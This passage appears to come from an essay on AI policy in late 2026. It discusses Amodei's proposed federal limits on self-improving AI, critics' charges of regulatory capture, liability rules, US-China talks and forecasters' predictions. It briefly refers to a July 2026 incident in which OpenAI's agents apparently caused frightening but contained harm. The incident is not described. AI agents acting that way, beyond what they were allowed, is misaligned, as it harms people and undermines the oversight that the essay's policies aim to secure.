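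At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all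 asked for strict limits on the same day.

This proposal goes further than the American laws because it would apply before a model reaches the public. It also targets the feedback loop in AI research that several XPT teams feared. The 90-day waiting period would give evaluators a chance to find problems before a new model helped shape its successor, while staff could continue their research with older models. Evaluators may need more than 90 days to find those problems.

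David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had made a related charge in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports the suggestion that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had prompted the new interest in reform, was "orchestrated". The suspicion is partly reasonable, because audits and licenses cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one, and the companies asking for limits are the leaders. But a rule can benefit the leaders and still reduce the danger, so the charge doesn't settle whether the rule is needed.

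Critics of the industry share the distrust but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow, and argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, sees the lack of trust as the main barrier to a pause, because it extends to safety advocates from inside the companies. The people who can best see the danger also have the most to gain from the rules. This obstacle appears in few of the XPT's arguments, and it could delay a response even when the warnings are correct.

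Sacks's alternative is product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Liability works well for common, moderate harms, because companies can estimate the cost and insure against it, but it works badly for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost a thousand times its assets, and nobody can sue after an extinction. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei supports both liability and regulation. Amodei would also let states go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

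Trump's position shifted slightly during the autumn. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary measures or narrow rules, and they leave little room for a power to block AI training.

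Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

An enforced pause is further away. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna planned another that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Neither is law. Even Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

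### China and the speed of diplomacy

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, steps that Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

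A hotline between the United States and China is useful if an AI system causes damage that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can only assess evidence and advise. There is still no international body with authority over American and Chinese developers.

The race affects even the proposals for slowing down. Amodei's plan is to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to limit sales of advanced chips to it. The limits could help, because a country with a comfortable lead can wait 90 days before using a new model without falling behind. But they also give China a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is an attempt to keep it behind, which would make an agreement harder.

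Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow the wider diplomatic route can be. The Science Diplomat reported that in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the UN in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Geneva talks are not entirely representative of AI diplomacy, because they work by consensus, so one country can hold up all the others. Two governments that both felt threatened could move much faster.

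### Two readings of the record

The optimists can point to events that fit their forecast well. As AI became more capable, public concern grew, governments passed the first laws, and a frightening but contained incident led the companies themselves to call for limits. In 2022 it would have been hard to imagine the heads of the leading laboratories asking for the government to have the power to block their training runs. Team 337's optimists had expected regulation only once AI became a risk, so they can argue that stronger rules will come when the danger is greater.

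If that last reply is allowed, almost no evidence can count against the argument, because its defenders can always say that a missing law means AI isn't dangerous enough yet. The reply was more persuasive before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents did roughly the kind of thing that skeptics had said would make people act. People did act, but more than four months later the United States had responded with a voluntary accord and a hotline. The critics had predicted this combination of late rules and competition with China. On the evidence so far, they have the better account of how governments behave, though four months is a short time to pass a law.

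The absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence of who was right. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the experts put it at 0.35%. Even if none happens by 2030, that will favor the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by a factor of only about 1.003.

Weak early laws do not show that later ones will fail. Governments strengthened the ozone treaty after signing it, though they never did the same for the ban on biological weapons.
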